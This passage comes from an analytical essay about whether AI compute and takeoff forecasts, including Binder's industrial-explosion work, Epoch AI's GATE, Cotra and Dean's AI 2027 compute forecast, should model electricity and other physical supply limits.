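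Much faster growth may be physically possible. Binder designed a solar power system made of thin plastic film that would last only a year and take little energy to make. It could double in ten days to a month, even when the factories and the time to build them are included. It would need plentiful robot labor and a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale.

A short payback time doesn't mean that anyone can build a plant quickly. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder notes that construction lags matter more as growth speeds up. For a sector that puts all its output into new plants, and commits everything a plant needs when construction starts,

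growth rate = e^(−growth rate × construction time) ÷ payback time

If a power plant took 30 days to generate the energy used to build it, and construction were instant, the power sector could double every three weeks. If each plant took two years to build, doubling would take about seven months, and if each took four years, about a year. Today's lead times would therefore slow an industrial takeoff far more than the energy needed to build power plants, unless AI and robots shortened them.

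Binder's results are upper limits. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, a shorter version of the argument in AI Frontiers, gives a doubling time of about a year. A forum user reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, and commented that the work shows such an explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is. Permits, local opposition and a reluctance to reinvest everything would slow it down.

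### How newer models treat energy

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates how investment in AI affects the world economy, but it has no variable for electricity supply. Energy appears in two places, both far from present conditions. One is an estimate of the most computation a dollar could ever buy, which assumes electricity eventually costs 1 cent per kilowatt-hour instead of 10. The other is a limit on the heat that computers can release without warming the planet too much.

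The default heat limit is 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, based on using 1% of the energy the Earth gives off. The limit works out to about 1.6 million GW, or more than 50,000 times the capacity of all AI data centers at the end of 2025. Even the lowest setting would allow AI to use as much energy as humanity does today, around 16,000 GW. These limits could matter after a long industrial takeoff, but they don't account for near-term constraints such as a developer's wait for a transformer in 2027.

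GATE does make rapid growth expensive. If *g* is the new compute added each year as a fraction of the existing stock, its default settings multiply the ordinary price of that compute by

((2*g* + 1)⁴ − 1) ÷ 8*g*

Adding half the existing stock in a year costs 3.75 times the ordinary price, and doubling the stock costs ten times. Epoch AI based the 2 in this formula on the roughly two years it takes to build a chip factory. The formula removes the assumption that developers can buy any amount of compute at a fixed price, but it still lets a rich enough buyer get the compute immediately. In its article on lead times, Epoch AI says that GATE doesn't model them very explicitly, and calls the model's recommendation to invest $25 trillion in AI today dubious.

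The AI Futures Project's model takes projected compute as an input. Its description mentions energy once, along with chip production, investment and recruiting, as a reason why growth in the inputs to AI research may slow. The model projects slower growth in compute and labor than the project's earlier model did, which delays its forecast for superhuman coding by about a year. A forecaster can account for power by working out the limit separately and lowering the compute projection, but events in the simulation can't change that projection. If AI starts to speed up the construction of power plants, for example, the model's projected compute doesn't increase.

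Some simpler tools do compare several limits. A teaching calculator from Stanford takes yearly growth rates for chips, memory, energy and networks and treats the lowest as the growth of the whole. With its default settings, energy is the bottleneck at 15% a year, compared with 45% for chips. The page describes the calculator as a toy, and it illustrates two mistakes that are easy to make when adding power to a model:

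- It compares growth rates instead of amounts. If power starts at twice what the chips need, then at these rates it takes three years to run short.
- It compares watts with FLOP/s. When chips become 40% more efficient each year, 15% more power supports 61% more computing, so energy would no longer be slower than chips.

The *Supply Capacity Model*, an anonymous online project, comes closer to the repaired equation. Its *Executive Summary* describes separate yearly limits for chips, power, data centers and capital spending. In its baseline scenario, capital spending is the binding constraint in 2030. In a scenario with scarce power and data centers, the world has 60% less compute in 2040 than in the baseline, a delay of about two and a half years. An anonymous model is weak evidence about 2040, but this one shows that the equation can be repaired with little more than a spreadsheet.

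### The case for leaving power out

Forecasters who ignored electricity were often looking decades ahead, which is long enough for a shortage to attract the investment that ends it. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* says that bottlenecks have made the most aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, but that money now going into equipment and chip factories could make electricity use after 2030 higher than expected. A forecast that extended the tight supply of 2026 to 2045 might be worse than one that ignored power completely.

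These models also have much larger sources of error than the omission of electricity. Davidson's best guess of a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute came with a plausible range of about 10-fold to 100-million-fold. In GATE, users can set the training compute needed to automate all tasks anywhere from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. At fourfold growth a year, it would take 13 years to cross that range. By comparison, the largest shortfall in the lead-time example causes a delay of 17 months.

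Adding a power limit to these forecasts in 2023, and changing nothing else, would have made them less accurate for the years since. A power limit can only lower projected compute, but both compute and algorithms improved faster than Davidson expected. The AI Futures Project reports that updating Davidson's model with recent data moves its date for human-level AI from about 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

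Forecasters also risk adding whichever limit was last in the news. Mytton recalls warning in 2024 that many claims about AI's energy use extrapolated too far from weak public data, and a forecaster who hurried to add power to a model that year might have relied on those claims. Power is also not the only limit forecasters could add. *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, around the time developers run out of natural text to train on.

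These arguments are much stronger for a 30-year forecast than for a three-year takeoff. Large uncertainty about other inputs doesn't justify the omission either, because errors in those inputs can make compute look more or less plentiful, while leaving out a limit always makes it look more plentiful.

Checking limits one at a time can also make a forecaster overconfident. Suppose a forecaster estimates that power, chips, data and money each have an 80% chance of being sufficient. If the four are independent, the chance that all are sufficient is 41%. Real limits are not independent, since an investment boom would ease several at once, but the chance that all four are sufficient is still lower than the chance for any one. A forecaster who adds power should therefore add the other serious limits too, and give a range for each.

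### Limits a forecaster could have found in advance

Cotra checked one input, spending, against the total supply by slowing its growth as it neared 1% of the largest economy's GDP. A forecaster could do the same for any physical input by converting the forecast into tonnes, chips or watts and calculating what share of the world's or a country's supply it would take.

Dean's compute forecast for *AI 2027* estimates when the supply of silicon wafers would limit AI chip production. In 2023 AI chips used at most 3% of the output of TSMC's two most advanced production lines. Dean calculated that even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would use no more than about 40% of that output by 2027, so wafers would not be a limit before then. Dean expected wafer supply to slow the growth of chip production after 2027, from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year.

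A large share only suggests a possible limit, so the forecaster has to ask whether supply can grow in time and whether buyers could use something else. Building 100,000 GW of Binder's solar design, for example, would take more cesium and more iodine than all known reserves contain, but manufacturers could extract iodine from seawater and probably design cells without cesium.

| Input and forecast | Share of supply | Could supply grow, or buyers switch? |
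|---|---|---|
| Electricity for Cotra's largest run, 2030 | Under 0.5% of average US generation | Yes nationally, but hard at a single site |
| Electricity for Cotra's largest run, 2040 | 4–17% of average US generation | Yes, if suppliers start years ahead |
| Advanced wafers for AI chips, Dean, 2027 | Up to 40% of two TSMC production lines | Slowly, since a new factory takes 4–5 years |
| Cesium for 100,000 GW of Binder's solar panels | More than known reserves | Probably, with a different cell design |

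Cotra could have run this test on electricity in 2020. If power per dollar stayed constant, the largest training run in the forecast would pass 1% of average US generation in about 2033. The largest run would need a gigawatt by about 2028, as much as a large aluminum smelter, so a test for a single site would have given an earlier warning.

Either test would have dated the problem too late, since developers were already struggling to find gigawatt sites in 2024. On Cotra's path, spending doubles every two years, so power demand grows about 1.4-fold a year. The suppliers in the lead-time example, who plan for 1.5-fold growth, would have kept up with that demand. To predict a shortage in the mid-2020s, Cotra would also have had to predict how fast developers would increase their spending.
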